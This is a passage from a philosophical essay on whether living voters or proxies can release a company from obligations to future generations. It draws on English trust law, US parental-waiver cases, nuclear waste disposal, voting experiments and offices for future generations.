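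Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) disagree. They give the example of Patty, whose line manager, on instructions from senior management, forbids her to use the bathroom outside scheduled breaks. The senior managers have authority over her only because the line manager accepts their instructions and can enforce them. They argue that judges and police officers can act for dead lawmakers in the same way, but only if the lawmakers meant to guide later people's conduct and the officials treat the inherited rules as reasons to act and have the power to enforce them.

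People who type on a QWERTY keyboard, by contrast, are not under the authority of Christopher Sholes, who introduced the layout in the 1870s. Replacing the layout might cost too much now, but Sholes never commanded anyone to use it.

Beckman would reply that later officials can always refuse. Magaña and González-Ricoy answer that all the line managers in a firm could refuse too, and this doesn't show that its senior managers lack authority. Refusing is also difficult, because replacing an inherited legal system takes effort and political agreement. On their view, subjection is strongest where a constitution is rigid and judges follow the drafters' intentions, weaker where the text is easy to amend, and absent after a revolution.

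The analogy is imperfect, since senior managers can sack Patty's boss and the dead can't sack a judge. Magaña and González-Ricoy admit this, but point out that a notary who carries out a will acts for a dead person who can't sack her either. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the word "rule". Both sides accept that the dead can't punish anyone and that inherited laws are hard to get rid of. Gosseries attributes this difficulty to disagreement among the living, some of whom want to keep the old laws.

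The dispute matters for Larkfield because the referendum's release could block a later claim in court only if officials of that time enforced it. Suppose the system injures a woman in 2110 and she sues. A judge who dismisses the case because voters released the company long before she was born is acting for those voters, as Patty's line manager acts for the people upstairs. Another judge might ask what authority the voters had over her claim, and let the case go ahead.

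The system would not need later people's cooperation. It would constrain them as the keyboard does, without commanding them, except that they could never replace it. Gosseries makes a similar complaint about theories on which people deserve a say only over laws that bind them. Destroying an island keeps visitors away more surely than a law against landing there. It would be odd, he says, if later people deserved a say over the colour of their ice cream but not over whether humanity survives. Effects that large would call for including later people in the decision, if that were possible. Since it isn't, he thinks the living are left with duties of justice and morality, and have to enforce the duties of justice on themselves.

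He also says the closest thing to enforcing a law on later people is depriving them of the means to break it, and gives opposition to some kinds of AI research as an example. Larkfield's promise has a little of this effect, because later people who want the system will have to build it themselves.

### Amending a protection and releasing a duty

The eternity clause covers articles 1 and 20 of the Basic Law but not article 20a, on which the climate order relied. Two-thirds of both chambers could therefore legally delete article 20a, which would end the state's constitutional obligation to protect the climate for later generations and make another case like *Neubauer* much weaker. But emissions would do the same damage in 2090 as before, and the people living then would not have agreed to the change, so any moral claim they have would remain.

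A constitutional protection can also outlast the duty it was meant to enforce. Suppose an eternity clause protected Larkfield's promise to wait until the system was proved safe. The company's duty would end with that proof, but a badly drafted clause might still forbid the system, and no majority could lawfully remove it.

Where the promise is written matters a good deal in law, though it does not affect the moral duty. A constitutional clause would take longer to remove than a licence condition, and until it was removed a court could stop the company from building. That delay could matter more to later people than the strength of their moral claim, since they won't be there to press it before the system is running.

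## Consent given on behalf of people who cannot give it

Neither a referendum nor a constitutional amendment can release Larkfield from its obligations to later generations unless someone alive has the authority to consent for them. According to Premise 4, nobody does. But parents consent to their children's operations, and since 1958 English judges have been able to approve changes to a family's trust on behalf of great-grandchildren who may never be born. If legal rules can establish when such consent is valid, perhaps the living can sometimes give it for later generations.

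### Four kinds of consent

Suppose Nadia wants to practise the drums on Sunday mornings in the flat she shares with Tom. If Tom says yes, he gives actual consent. If she asks for any objections by Friday, and Tom reads her message but doesn't object, he gives tacit consent. If Tom can't be reached but would have said yes because he loves the drums, she has only his hypothetical consent. If Tom left his brother in charge of his affairs and the brother says yes, she has proxy consent.

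People not yet born can't give actual consent, or tacit consent in Madison's sense, which requires someone who exists and could have objected. Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, a book about nuclear waste, argues that a prediction that they will agree once they are born doesn't count as consent either. If it did, anyone could get around a person's refusal today by predicting that the person would later agree.

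That leaves hypothetical and proxy consent.

### What later people would have agreed to

Contractualists hold that a rule is fair if people would agree to it under fair conditions. In the best-known version of these conditions, proposed by the philosopher John Rawls, people choose principles without knowing their social class, their talents or which generation they belong to. Shrader-Frechette reads Rawls as implying that these people would choose to share risks, resources and goods equally across generations, and to have each generation pass on more capital and technology than it received to make up for the resources it had used.

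Larkfield could try this approach by considering somebody who didn't know whether she would be born in 1990 or 2190. She might want the system built if it would probably cure diseases for two centuries. But she might also notice that the risk would be shared unequally, since the living would get the profits and the first cures while later people would live with the danger for longest.

The fact that someone would consent to something does not mean that they have consented. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, and on Tuesday you learned that it was valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that you would have agreed on Monday.

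A contractualist can reply that hypothetical agreement is a test of whether we could justify an act to the people it affects, not a form of actual consent. A surgeon is justified in operating on an unconscious man because he needs the operation and can't answer. Saying that he would have agreed means that the operation serves his interests and, as far as anyone knows, his values.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't give Larkfield what it wants. If Tom had said yes, Nadia could drum without worrying about it. If he only would have said yes, she should probably tell him when he gets back, and stop if he minds. Similarly, an argument that later people would reasonably accept the system might show that Larkfield's duty gives way, or that the duty never covered this case, but it wouldn't show that anyone had released the company.

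Hypothetical consent is also weaker for the unborn than for Tom. Nadia knows that Tom loves the drums, but nobody knows the tastes of someone who will be born in 2190. We can rely only on what nearly everyone needs, such as clean air, fertile soil and somewhere to live. We can infer more from those needs about what to protect than about which gambles people would take.

### Signing for the unborn under English trust law

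In a trust, trustees hold property for other people, the beneficiaries. Suppose a woman leaves shares in trust for her son during his life and then for his children. The son and his two grown-up daughters want to change the terms to save tax. If they were the only possible beneficiaries, they could generally do so by agreement. But the son might have another child, who would have a stake in the trust and cannot yet consent.

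In the 1954 case of *Chapman v Chapman*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to let judges approve a change to a trust on behalf of infants and unborn people. The trustees wanted the change only to avoid estate duty. Lord Simonds, the Lord Chancellor, said that it was not a court's job to alter a trust because somebody thought the change would be good for an infant.

Four years later Parliament gave judges the power. Under section 1 of the *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court may approve a change on behalf of children and others who can't consent, people who might qualify as beneficiaries later (such as a future husband), and "any person unborn". Anyone may propose the change, but the court must refuse it unless it would benefit the person for whom the court is agreeing, except where that person has a particular kind of uncertain interest. Adults who already have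 an interest in the trust generally must decide for themselves.

*Swan & Ors v Gibbs & Ors* (2020), a High Court of Justice case, concerned the Cayzer family's trusts, which held shares in companies the family controls. The main beneficiaries were James Cayzer-Colvin, aged 55, and his daughters Mollie, 24, and Lily, 21. Some of the trusts were due to end in about 2050, when James and his daughters, if still alive, would own the property outright. The family wanted the trusts to run for 125 years instead, with James and his daughters receiving an income for life. The change would save tax and make the family less likely to have to sell shares to outsiders.

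One of the trustees, Dominic Gibbs, considered the plan from the point of view of the unborn beneficiaries, and a barrister, Judith Bryant, wrote an opinion for him. The plan was easy to justify for most of them, because the property would no longer leave the trusts before it could reach them.

The hard case was another child James might have before Mollie turned 25 on 30 September 2020. Like her sisters, that child would have had a chance of owning a share of one fund outright, and the plan would take that chance away. The judge, Master Teverson, gave his decision on 15 May, so the child would almost certainly have had to be conceived already. He said the court must nevertheless assume that she would be born, and consider the likely circumstances if she were. He approved the plan. The child would lose one advantage, but James would also give up his right to own a larger fund outright, and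 her sisters were asking for the same change to their own shares.

This is a serious way to treat somebody who will probably never exist. Still, both barristers at the hearing argued for approval, so only the judge could refuse on her behalf, and he relied partly on what her sisters wanted. A proxy who has never met the person they represent can hardly avoid asking what similar people would choose, so hypothetical consent still serves as evidence.

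The Act is a better guide to how a proxy should behave than to whether the living have authority over the claims of the unborn. An unborn child's interest in a trust is a gift from somebody who could have left her nothing, and the law that recognises the gift can also determine who may alter it. That reasoning doesn't extend to her claim not to drink from a poisoned well, which isn't a gift from anybody.

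### Parents who sign away a child's claim

American courts have dealt with a closer case, in which a parent gives up a child's claim to compensation before the child gets hurt.

In December 2002 Anastasia Hojnowski signed a form so that her twelve-year-old son Andrew could use a skate park in New Jersey. The form waived many of his possible claims against the owner, Vans. The next month, according to the family, an aggressive skateboarder whom Andrew's parents had already complained about forced him off a ramp, and he broke his thigh bone. In *Andrew Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park, et als* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held by five votes to two that his mother could not waive his claim.

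New Jersey already required a court's approval before a parent could settle a child's claim after an injury. The majority thought children needed just as much protection before an injury, when a parent may not have read the form. It also reasoned that a company can inspect its ramps, train its staff and buy insurance, while a child can't do any of this. If waivers signed in advance were enforceable, the company would have less reason to be careful, and a badly hurt child whose parents couldn't pay for his care might have no other way to get it.

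Vans reasonably replied that parents, who are free not to sue on a child's behalf, should also be free to promise not to. The court answered that a parent who doesn't sue only delays the claim, because the child can bring it himself until two years after he comes of age, whereas a waiver would end it for good. The court did let the mother commit Andrew to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, because that changed where he could bring his claim without taking it away. The two dissenting judges would have let her sign the waiver too, provided that a court or arbitrator found it reasonable.

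The Supreme Court of Ohio had reached the opposite conclusion in *Zivich v. Mentor Soccer Club, Inc.* (1998). Seven-year-old Bryan Zivich was celebrating a win in a practice game by swinging on an unanchored goal when it fell on him and broke his collarbone and three ribs. His mother had signed a release when she registered him, and the court held that it bound him and that he couldn't cancel it as an adult.

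The court thought that many of the volunteers the club depended on would quit if they risked being sued, and that children would then lose cheap organised sport. It also pointed out that parents already make more serious decisions for their children, such as whether to accept medical treatment. And Pamela Zivich had no financial motive to sign. By giving up damages she was agreeing to bear the cost of an accident herself, which made it easier to believe that she was thinking of Bryan. This last point is strong but limited, because Bryan still had to suffer the broken ribs, and a child with a lifelong disability may outlive the parents who agreed to pay.

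The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Ohio ruling covers only negligence by volunteers and sponsors of non-profit sport. The New Jersey judges found that every published decision upholding a parent's waiver involved a non-commercial activity, and they did not decide whether waivers for such activities are enforceable.

Other courts have questioned whether a parent has this sort of authority. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Woodman v. Kera LLC* (2010), Justice Young wrote that, special circumstances aside, a parent can't bind a child by contract. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania went further than New Jersey in *Santiago v. Philly Trampoline Park, LLC* (2025), which concerned two young children hurt at trampoline parks. It held that a parent's signature didn't commit a child to arbitration. The lower court had explained that parents, as guardians of a child's person, can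 decide about her care but have no authority over her property unless a court makes them guardians of that too.

The Pennsylvania court also had to decide whether one parent's signature bound the other. It repeated an old rule that an agent can't give himself authority by claiming to have it. The authority has to come from something done by the person he claims to act for. The park had shown only that the parents were married and that one of them had signed. Larkfield's voters would have even less evidence of authority, since the unborn, as Paine pointed out, can't have delegated anything.

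Guardians can usually press a claim more freely than they can give one up. Andrew's parents could sue for him, but they would have needed approval to settle. This difference matters for proposals to appoint guardians for people not yet born. The Science and Environmental Health Network (2008), in *Models for Protecting the Environment for Future Generations*, proposes guardians who would promote later people's "best interests". Someone could want such a guardian to go to court to protect a river for people born in 2100 and still deny that the guardian may consent to someone poisoning it.

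### Nuclear waste

Shrader-Frechette discusses a plan to bury America's high-level radioactive waste permanently under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Some of the waste would still be dangerous after more than 10,000 years, but people could retrieve it only for the first fifty, and nobody would monitor it for leaks after that. She asks whether elected representatives could consent to the plan for later generations, as they do for citizens now.

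She thinks not. The two or three generations who enjoy the electricity are a small minority of all the people the waste may affect, so their votes aren't a majority decision in the relevant sense. They hadn't clearly agreed either, since 80 per cent of Nevadans opposed the site. She also quotes Rawls, who thought people should put up with a majority's unjust laws only if the burden of injustice falls more or less evenly over time. With buried waste, later people get most of the risk and little of the benefit.

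She then applies the medical standards for informed consent. A patient must receive the relevant facts, understand them, choose freely and be competent to choose. Geologists couldn't say how the site would behave over 10,000 years, so nobody could pass on the facts or understand them. Future people had no way to refuse. She doubts that the living were choosing freely either. Under federal law a state could get millions of dollars a year for accepting the waste, but only if it gave up its right to veto the site. The nuclear industry was also planning a $9 million advertising campaign in Nevada.

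Some of this is less convincing. Nevadans might have objected to nuclear waste near them however safe it was, so their opposition is weak evidence of what people in the year 5000 would want. Uncertainty doesn't always rule out consent either. Patients can validly consent to an experimental drug with unknown side effects if the doctor tells them the effects are unknown. Shrader-Frechette concedes that consent is never perfect, but makes the more cautious and better claim that acting on it becomes harder to justify as the risk and the uncertainty grow.

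The usual defence of burying radioactive waste is that the generation that made it should deal with it and not leave its descendants to guard it. A board of the US National Research Council said in 1990 that there was a strong worldwide consensus for disposal deep underground. Shrader-Frechette would rather store the waste above ground for a century, where people can watch it and perhaps find a way to make it less harmful. But somebody would have to pay for guards and repairs, and she herself cites a warning from the US Environmental Protection Agency that we can't count on institutions to look after the waste for more than a hundred years. If a war or an economic collapse drove the guards away in 2080, buried waste would probably be safer. People born in 2060 would also not have consented to guarding the waste, just as they would not have consented to a leak.

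Because the waste already exists, every option imposes something on later people without their consent. The best the living can do is choose the option that treats those people best. If that is burial, then burying the waste carries out a duty to later people, and the defence doesn't need proxy consent. But it doesn't release anyone from obligations to later people either. If the canisters leak in 800 years, the people whose water they poison will not have waived any of those obligations.

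In a later article, *Duties to Future Generations, Proxy Consent, Intra- and Intergenerational Equity*, Shrader-Frechette (2000) asks whether to spend billions on securing the waste or on present needs, assuming in the second case that later people will be better able to cope. Somebody who chooses the second option may honestly believe that assumption, but she also gets to spend the money.

### Four conditions for a valid release

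These cases yield four conditions for a proxy's release of someone else's claim. The release should benefit the people represented. The proxy should have no interest that conflicts with theirs and should know enough to judge. The people represented should be able to undo the release later.

The following case seems to meet all four conditions. In 1920 a water company promised a town that it would maintain a dam for ever, for the sake of the townspeople's descendants. Engineers now find that the dam is cracking and that removing it would be safer than repairing it, but today's residents would then have to pay more for piped water. The town council releases the company from its promise. Later residents gain, the people deciding lose money, engineers understand dams fairly well, and a later council could build a new dam on the same site.

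If anyone can release a duty owed to the unborn, this council can. But if the engineers' report left no room for doubt that the dam was bad for the descendants, the council released nothing. The promise was for the descendants' good, so it had already stopped requiring the company to maintain the dam, and the council only noticed this. If instead the case was close enough that the council could reasonably have decided either way, and the company's duty depends on the council's decision, then the council has a narrow power in Hohfeld's sense. English judges seem to have a similar power over trusts.

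Parliament gave the judges their power, but it is less clear where the council would get its power, since the descendants never appointed it. Perhaps the council would have authority because somebody has to decide, nobody else can, and waiting would do harm. A passer-by may agree to an ambulance for an unconscious stranger for the same reasons. Meeting the four conditions wouldn't be enough without some such source of authority, because even a kind and well-informed neighbour can't consent for your child. If the council's authority does come from the need to decide now, it ends when the decision can wait for the people affected.

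#### Benefit

The 1958 Act makes an exception to the requirement of benefit. Some trusts pay a person an income but let the trustees use it as they see fit to support him and his family if, for example, he goes bankrupt. A court may approve a change on behalf of people who would benefit only in that event, without finding that the change is good for them. Perhaps Parliament thought such interests too slight to block a change. Outside trust law, parents sometimes let a healthy girl give bone marrow to a sick brother. One can say that she benefits by keeping her brother, but most people would probably accept the decision even if she were too young to know him. So a proxy may sometimes accept a small harm to one person for the sake of a large benefit to another, though this would not justify taking the girl's heart.

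Benefit includes more than money. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts*, a 1968 case, a family wanted to move its trust to Jersey, where the man who had set it up now lived. The Court of Appeal refused because it thought uprooting children from England simply to avoid tax was not good for them. A court must also consider each beneficiary or group for whom it is agreeing, so it cannot rely on a benefit to the family as a whole. A proxy for later generations would likewise have to do more than show that people will be richer on average.

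Proxies for later generations also face a difficulty that does not arise in the trust cases. A judge can ask whether a change is good for James's next child because the court treats her as the same child whether or not the judge approves it. If a decision is large enough to change who is born, a proxy may be unable to make that comparison.

#### Conflict of interest

Nobody who consents for another person can be strictly free of self-interest. A mother who signs a form for her child at a skate park may also want some time to herself. The law usually has someone else check the decision, such as a judge or a separate representative. This works less well between generations, because any judge would also be alive now and might benefit from the decision, for example through cheaper electricity.

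A conflict of interest matters much less when the proxy stands to lose by the release, as Pamela Zivich did and as the townspeople with the dam would. Such cases are probably rare, because people seldom ask to be released from a duty unless it burdens them, and when it burdens a whole generation, the people deciding will usually be better off without it.

#### Information

Proxies often have to act without knowing the outcome. In *Re Cohen's Will Trusts* (1959), an English judge held that if the outcome of a change is uncertain, the court should be prepared to take a risk for a child that an adult would take for himself.

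Some future needs are too distant to judge, though. In the 2011 case of *Wright and Another v Gater and Others*, the family of a three-year-old wanted to delay his inheritance to save tax. The judge refused the original plan, partly because nobody could predict whether the boy would need protecting from his own money when he came of age, but approved a modified one. If a judge cannot predict what one boy will need in fifteen years, even with his family in court, it is hard to believe that anyone can predict what strangers will need in 10,000 years. An emergency can justify deciding for others without this knowledge, but only when waiting to find out more would be worse.

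#### Room to undo

Consent given for someone else can be legally valid even when its effects can't be undone. A child can't get her appendix back, and no one thinks this invalidates her parents' consent to the operation. Bryan Zivich couldn't cancel his mother's release, and the members of Ngāi Tahu can't reopen their settlement. In a judgment published by The National Archives, an English judge explained why a trustee could lawfully "in effect" eliminate the interests of children and unborn people in a trust. He wrote down his reasons for their benefit because they would one day want to know why he had allowed it.

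A proxy can consent to removing a child's appendix because she gains a great deal from the operation and can't safely wait until she is eighteen. The argument for deciding on her behalf is much weaker when the decision can wait. *In re T's Settlement Trusts* (1964) concerned a girl about to come of age whose family wanted to tie up her share of a trust for life. The judge raised the possibility of leaving the matter until she could decide for herself. He refused the plan because it amounted to a completely new trust, but he approved a milder version that postponed her control of the money.

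A proxy may therefore be able to fall short on one condition if the others are clearly met. But when people make an irreversible decision in ignorance and profit from it, they meet no other condition that could compensate for these failures.

### A small risk of losing everything

Parents routinely accept a small risk of total loss on a child's behalf in return for a gain. A general anaesthetic very occasionally kills a healthy child, and parents accept that risk so that a surgeon can straighten a squint. They also accept the risk of a fatal crash when they drive their children to the beach. The principle in *Re Cohen* allows risks with money too, which Clements and Abass (2018), in *Complete Equity and Trusts*, describe as a bargain that a reasonable adult would be prepared to accept. If a proxy could never risk everything, parents would have to keep their children indoors, and even there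 the children would be at some risk.

The squint operation is acceptable because doctors know roughly how large the risk is, and the child who bears it is the one who will see better. Surgeons also learn from the rare deaths, which makes the operation safer for later children. A risk to everyone at once might be just as small for each person, but if the disaster happened, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

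Parents deciding for a child can also take into account whether she is timid or bold. A proxy for billions of strangers has to choose one level of risk for all of them. If the proxy gambles and loses, people who would have refused the gamble lose everything. If the proxy declines, people who would have accepted it miss out on a gain, which is usually much less serious. A proxy who doesn't know what people would want should therefore lean towards caution.

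Small risks also add up. Suppose that each generation, for reasons that seem good at the time, accepts a 1 per cent chance of total loss. The chance of avoiding that loss for 25 generations is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent. After 69 generations it is about 50 per cent, even though each generation took only a small risk.

None of this applies in the same way if declining is also dangerous. A child with a failing heart may have a 60 per cent chance of dying without an operation and a 5 per cent chance of dying in it. Her parents should obviously agree, because the operation makes her death less likely. A generation facing an asteroid could reasonably try a risky way of deflecting it for the same reason, without asking anyone born later.

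Consent on behalf of future people is doubtful when the risk is taken for a gain and nothing forces the choice. If the gain will still be available in thirty years, some of the people who would bear the risk will by then be able to decide for themselves. Waiting may harm a living person with an incurable disease, who may not have thirty years, but she can ask for the treatment in her own name. Her need might be urgent enough to override what the living owe to later people, without anyone having to claim that they had agreed.

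## How well votes and representatives protect future people

Nobody has appointed Larkfield's 81 per cent as proxies for the unborn. But majorities often bind people who voted against them, without needing their permission. Perhaps the voters have the same sort of authority over later people.

### What a majority may decide for others

Suppose a town votes by 6,000 to 4,000 to build a swimming pool and raise taxes to pay for it. Joan can't swim and voted against it, but most people would say that she has to pay her share. One reason is that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. Another is that she can try to get the decision reversed. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, says part of democracy is that citizens should have a voice in making the laws that bind them. He also points out that a later majority can overrule even an absolute majority.

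These reasons at least apply to Joan, though Madison would have added that she must first have agreed to majority rule. They don't apply to a woman born in 2150, who has no vote in Larkfield's referendum and can't reverse the result if nobody can switch off the system.

Joan's grandson is a harder case. He is six, so he had no vote either, and he may still be paying for the pool when he is thirty. Most people would think the decision still binds him, presumably because he will get a vote while the town can still sell the pool or fill it in. The same goes for his sister, who isn't born yet. So a majority probably has some authority over people who come later, as long as they can still change what it decided.

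Even Joan doesn't have to accept everything the majority decides. If a builder carelessly drops a girder on her foot, the town can't vote away what he owes her. Larkfield's voters want to excuse the company from a similar obligation to people who haven't been born.

### The all-affected principle

Many democratic theorists think a decision should involve more people than those who live under the resulting law. *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) defends a version of this all-affected principle. In Ekeli's version, if a collective decision seriously affects someone's living conditions and prospects, that person should be able to influence it and to take part or have a representative. Even if Beckman is right that our laws can't bind the people of 2150, Larkfield's system would affect them.

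The worldwide referendum partly meets the principle, because it includes billions of living people whom the system might harm and whom a national vote would have left out. It still leaves out everyone born later. Ekeli thinks the principle implies that a decision that seriously affects future people isn't legitimate unless they have had a voice in it.

Nearly every large decision would violate a strict version of this principle, including good ones such as a vote to close a leaking reactor, which also affects the people of 2150. Ekeli therefore asks for representation only where it is possible and desirable overall, and he accepts that other considerations may outweigh the principle. He treats it as a guide to reforming institutions and gives it the most weight when people's basic interests are at stake.

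The principle gives future people a claim to be heard. But their representatives, like a child's guardian in court, may have the authority to press their claims but not to waive them. Ekeli admits that future people can't authorise their representatives or vote them out, and he regards this problem as unavoidable.

### Presentism

Thompson calls democracy's bias towards the living "presentism". People generally prefer a benefit now to a benefit later, and politicians who respond to voters write that preference into law. Supporters of democracy also tend to trust people to judge their own interests, which in practice means asking people who already exist. Ministers want results before they leave office. Thompson thinks the large number of older people helps to explain why American workers pay for pensions more generous than they can expect to receive.

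He sees a good side to the bias because a government that has to please living voters is less likely to sacrifice a whole generation to a zealot's plan for mankind.

Voters have children and grandchildren, so they won't ignore the future completely. But Thompson argues that this connection weakens over generations, and many policies have their largest effects a century or more ahead. He also rejects the idea that we can ignore later people because we don't know what they will want. Where we don't know, he thinks we have more reason to leave them able to decide for themselves.

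This leads Thompson to "democratic trusteeship", the view that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process, without trying to look after everything that might be good for later people. He adapts Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave enough, and as good, for others. In Thompson's version, each generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has. A more demanding version would require it to leave them as much as it can without reducing its own control.

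Thompson's trustees are supposed to protect the democratic process, and approving a system that nobody could ever switch off would give part of it away. They have no authority to do that in exchange for better medicine, even if, as Larkfield might argue, its system would strengthen later democracies by making their citizens healthier and better informed.

### Voting on a shared pool

None of this shows whether living voters would in fact treat later people badly. Researchers have studied this with games played for money. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put players into groups of five, each group representing a generation. Each player could take up to 20 units from a pool of 100. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another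 would follow.

When the players chose individually, 68 per cent of them took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 games still had a pool for the second group, two had one for the third, and none had one for the fourth. A few greedy players were enough to cause this. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone.

The researchers then had the players vote on how much to take, and gave everyone the median amount. If three players vote for 10 and two for 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool survives. All 20 pools in this version survived until the game ended. Voting also worked fairly well when the researchers lowered the limit, although each cut of 10 units reduced a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points.

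Voting failed in another version of the game, in which three players had to follow the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. In simulations of longer games based on the players' actual decisions, 84 per cent of the pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 per cent did when it bound three of the five players.

This result favours voting, but it doesn't help Larkfield much. Hauser and colleagues point out that selfish players would vote to empty the pool, so voting saved it only because most players wanted to save it. If three players had voted for 20, the two who wanted to save the pool would have had to help empty it. In the referendum 81 per cent want to lift the restraint, so the median voter does too. Hauser's players also knew exactly where the limit was, whereas nobody knows how dangerous Larkfield's system is.

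The same researchers found that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after accounting for income, education and several other differences. But democracies differ from other countries in so many ways that it is hard to know how much of this is due to voting.

### Someone to speak for the next group

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tried giving later generations a spokesperson. Groups of three students had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money. For the first group, Option A was worth 3,600 yen and Option B 2,700. Choosing A reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while choosing B left them unchanged. By choosing A, each group could gain 900 yen, or about three US dollars a head at the time, at the next group's expense.

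In some chains of groups, one student drew a card telling her to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, though her own pay still depended on what her group chose. Groups with such a spokesperson chose B 21 times out of 35 (60 per cent), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28 per cent) for groups without one. The other two students in groups with a spokesperson seem to have changed their minds too, since 54 per cent of them ended up favouring B, against 28 per cent of students in ordinary groups.

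The spokesperson mattered most in groups where a questionnaire classed at least one member as not especially cooperative. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose B, compared with none of the nine without one. The spokesperson made no clear difference in groups where all three members were cooperative.

The numbers are small, and the 60 groups weren't independent, because each could see the choices of earlier groups in its chain. Among the first groups in each chain, five of the seven with a spokesperson chose B, compared with one of the five without. Kamijo and colleagues also worry that Japanese students may have been trying to please the professors who gave the instructions.

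Later researchers have mostly varied these games, and their results are mixed:

- Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had people play alone. Each player first said what she would want if she belonged to the next generation, then made her own choice. This made sustainable choices more common.
- Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, found that players cooperated more if they had an even chance of inheriting the pool themselves. The effect disappeared when they heard recordings of people chatting, perhaps because the noise suggested a crowd.
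- *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People chose more selfishly when the benefits would go to future members of another group, including when the groups were Japan and China.

The last two results are a little discouraging for Larkfield's case. The voters will not be alive in 2190 to live with the consequences, and they may think of the people alive then as strangers.

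Kamijo's spokespeople also show why representing someone differs from consenting for her. Of the 33 whose final opinions researchers could classify, ten favoured Option A, perhaps because the others in their group persuaded them or because they wanted the money. If their group then chose A, the next group had 900 yen less to choose from. The members of that next group had not agreed to this, even though a stranger had been picked by a card draw to speak for them.

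### What such games can't show

The players had little to lose. Someone who gives up three dollars for the next group might not give up a drug that could save her husband. But people might also be more careful with the survival of humanity than with a pool of tokens. We can't tell from the games which is more likely.

These experiments also can't reproduce extinction. When Hauser's players emptied a pool, a later group could still arrive and find nothing left. If a real decision ended humanity, there would be no later group, and no experiment can make its participants' existence depend on an earlier player's choice.

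Kamijo's experiment also took only about 90 minutes, and the students could see the later groups in the waiting room. Everyone wanted money, so the spokespeople knew what to ask for. In Ekeli's example, by contrast, a majority wants more nuclear power to protect future people from global warming and a minority opposes it to protect them from nuclear accidents, so a sincere spokesperson for the future could take either side.

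### Offices for future generations

Some countries have given an official or a committee the job of protecting future people. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes four well-known examples.

| Office | Main powers | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | Could demand information, give opinions on bills and take time to prepare them | Set up in 2001, abolished after one term |
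| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | Could suspend decisions and take legal action | Set up in 2007, reduced to a deputy ombudsman in 2011 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Responds to the government's long-term report | Set up in 1993, permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Can review public bodies, which must explain publicly if they reject a recommendation | Set up under a 2015 Act, still active in 2026 |

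Only the two offices that could delay decisions lost their powers. Four cases don't prove much, but the Israeli one suggests why this might happen. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations reports that parliament had to send it every bill, and that committees had to invite the commissioner to debates on the bills he selected and give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. The law gave him no veto, but he could make committees wait. According to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, the World Future Council, a campaigning organisation, considered this power an informal veto.

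Shlomo Shoham, the only person who ever held the post, used this power rarely and behind the scenes, because using it risked antagonising everyone. The office closed anyway. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) reports that Knesset members disliked the commission's cost and its interference in their work. One complained that an outsider was "determining morally what is good and what is bad". In 2021 five members introduced a bill to set up a new commission, but Averchenkova and colleagues still list the office as having ended in 2006.

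The Welsh commissioner has had more success, despite having less power. She opposed a plan to spend £1.4 billion on a motorway around Newport, arguing that the money would be better spent on public transport because a quarter of Welsh families had no car. The first minister cancelled the road in 2019 and, according to Averchenkova and colleagues, said publicly that the 2015 Act had been instrumental in the decision. But someone who worked closely with the office told them that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things from happening".

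Finland's committee consists of members of parliament, so parliament has little ground to complain of outside interference. The committee doesn't take part in routine lawmaking. Averchenkova and colleagues think such committees do best when they stay out of everyday politics, which makes them easier to keep, although it also makes ignoring them easier.

These offices can warn, advise and sometimes delay, but none can consent to a loss on behalf of later people. If the Welsh commissioner had welcomed the motorway, that wouldn't have waived the complaint of a child born beside it in 2060 about the fumes. The Israeli commissioner came closest to having this power, because he could agree changes to a bill with a committee and then didn't have to submit an opinion, but such an agreement settled only his own objection.

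Some spokespeople have no official appointment. The acting ombudsperson for future generations in the Netherlands, for example, appointed himself. That gives him no power to release anyone from a duty, but nobody needs authority to object that a policy is unfair to future people.

### Giving a minority the power to delay

Ekeli would give the task of protecting future people to elected legislators. If at least a third of them believed that a bill could seriously harm posterity, they could postpone its final passage until after the next election or call a referendum, to be held one to two years later. This minority could never block a bill permanently. It would have to present a plausible case that the bill could cause such harm, and its opponents would then have to rebut that case. A court would settle disputes about whether the case was good enough.

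An opposition party might invent harms to posterity to delay bills it disliked for other reasons. Ekeli answers that the party would have to defend its case in public, and that voters would probably punish obvious abuse. He also expects insincere arguments to do some good, because even a cynical claim about the year 2100 can make people look into what will happen then. This seems optimistic, although a court that could throw out weak cases would help limit abuse.

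The proposal might not have stopped Larkfield. If the legislature were divided like the voters, only 19 per cent of its members would oppose the release, well short of a third. Even if the opponents had enough seats, a majority of legislators or voters would make the final decision. A delay of a year or two might still be valuable, because somebody could test the system in that time.

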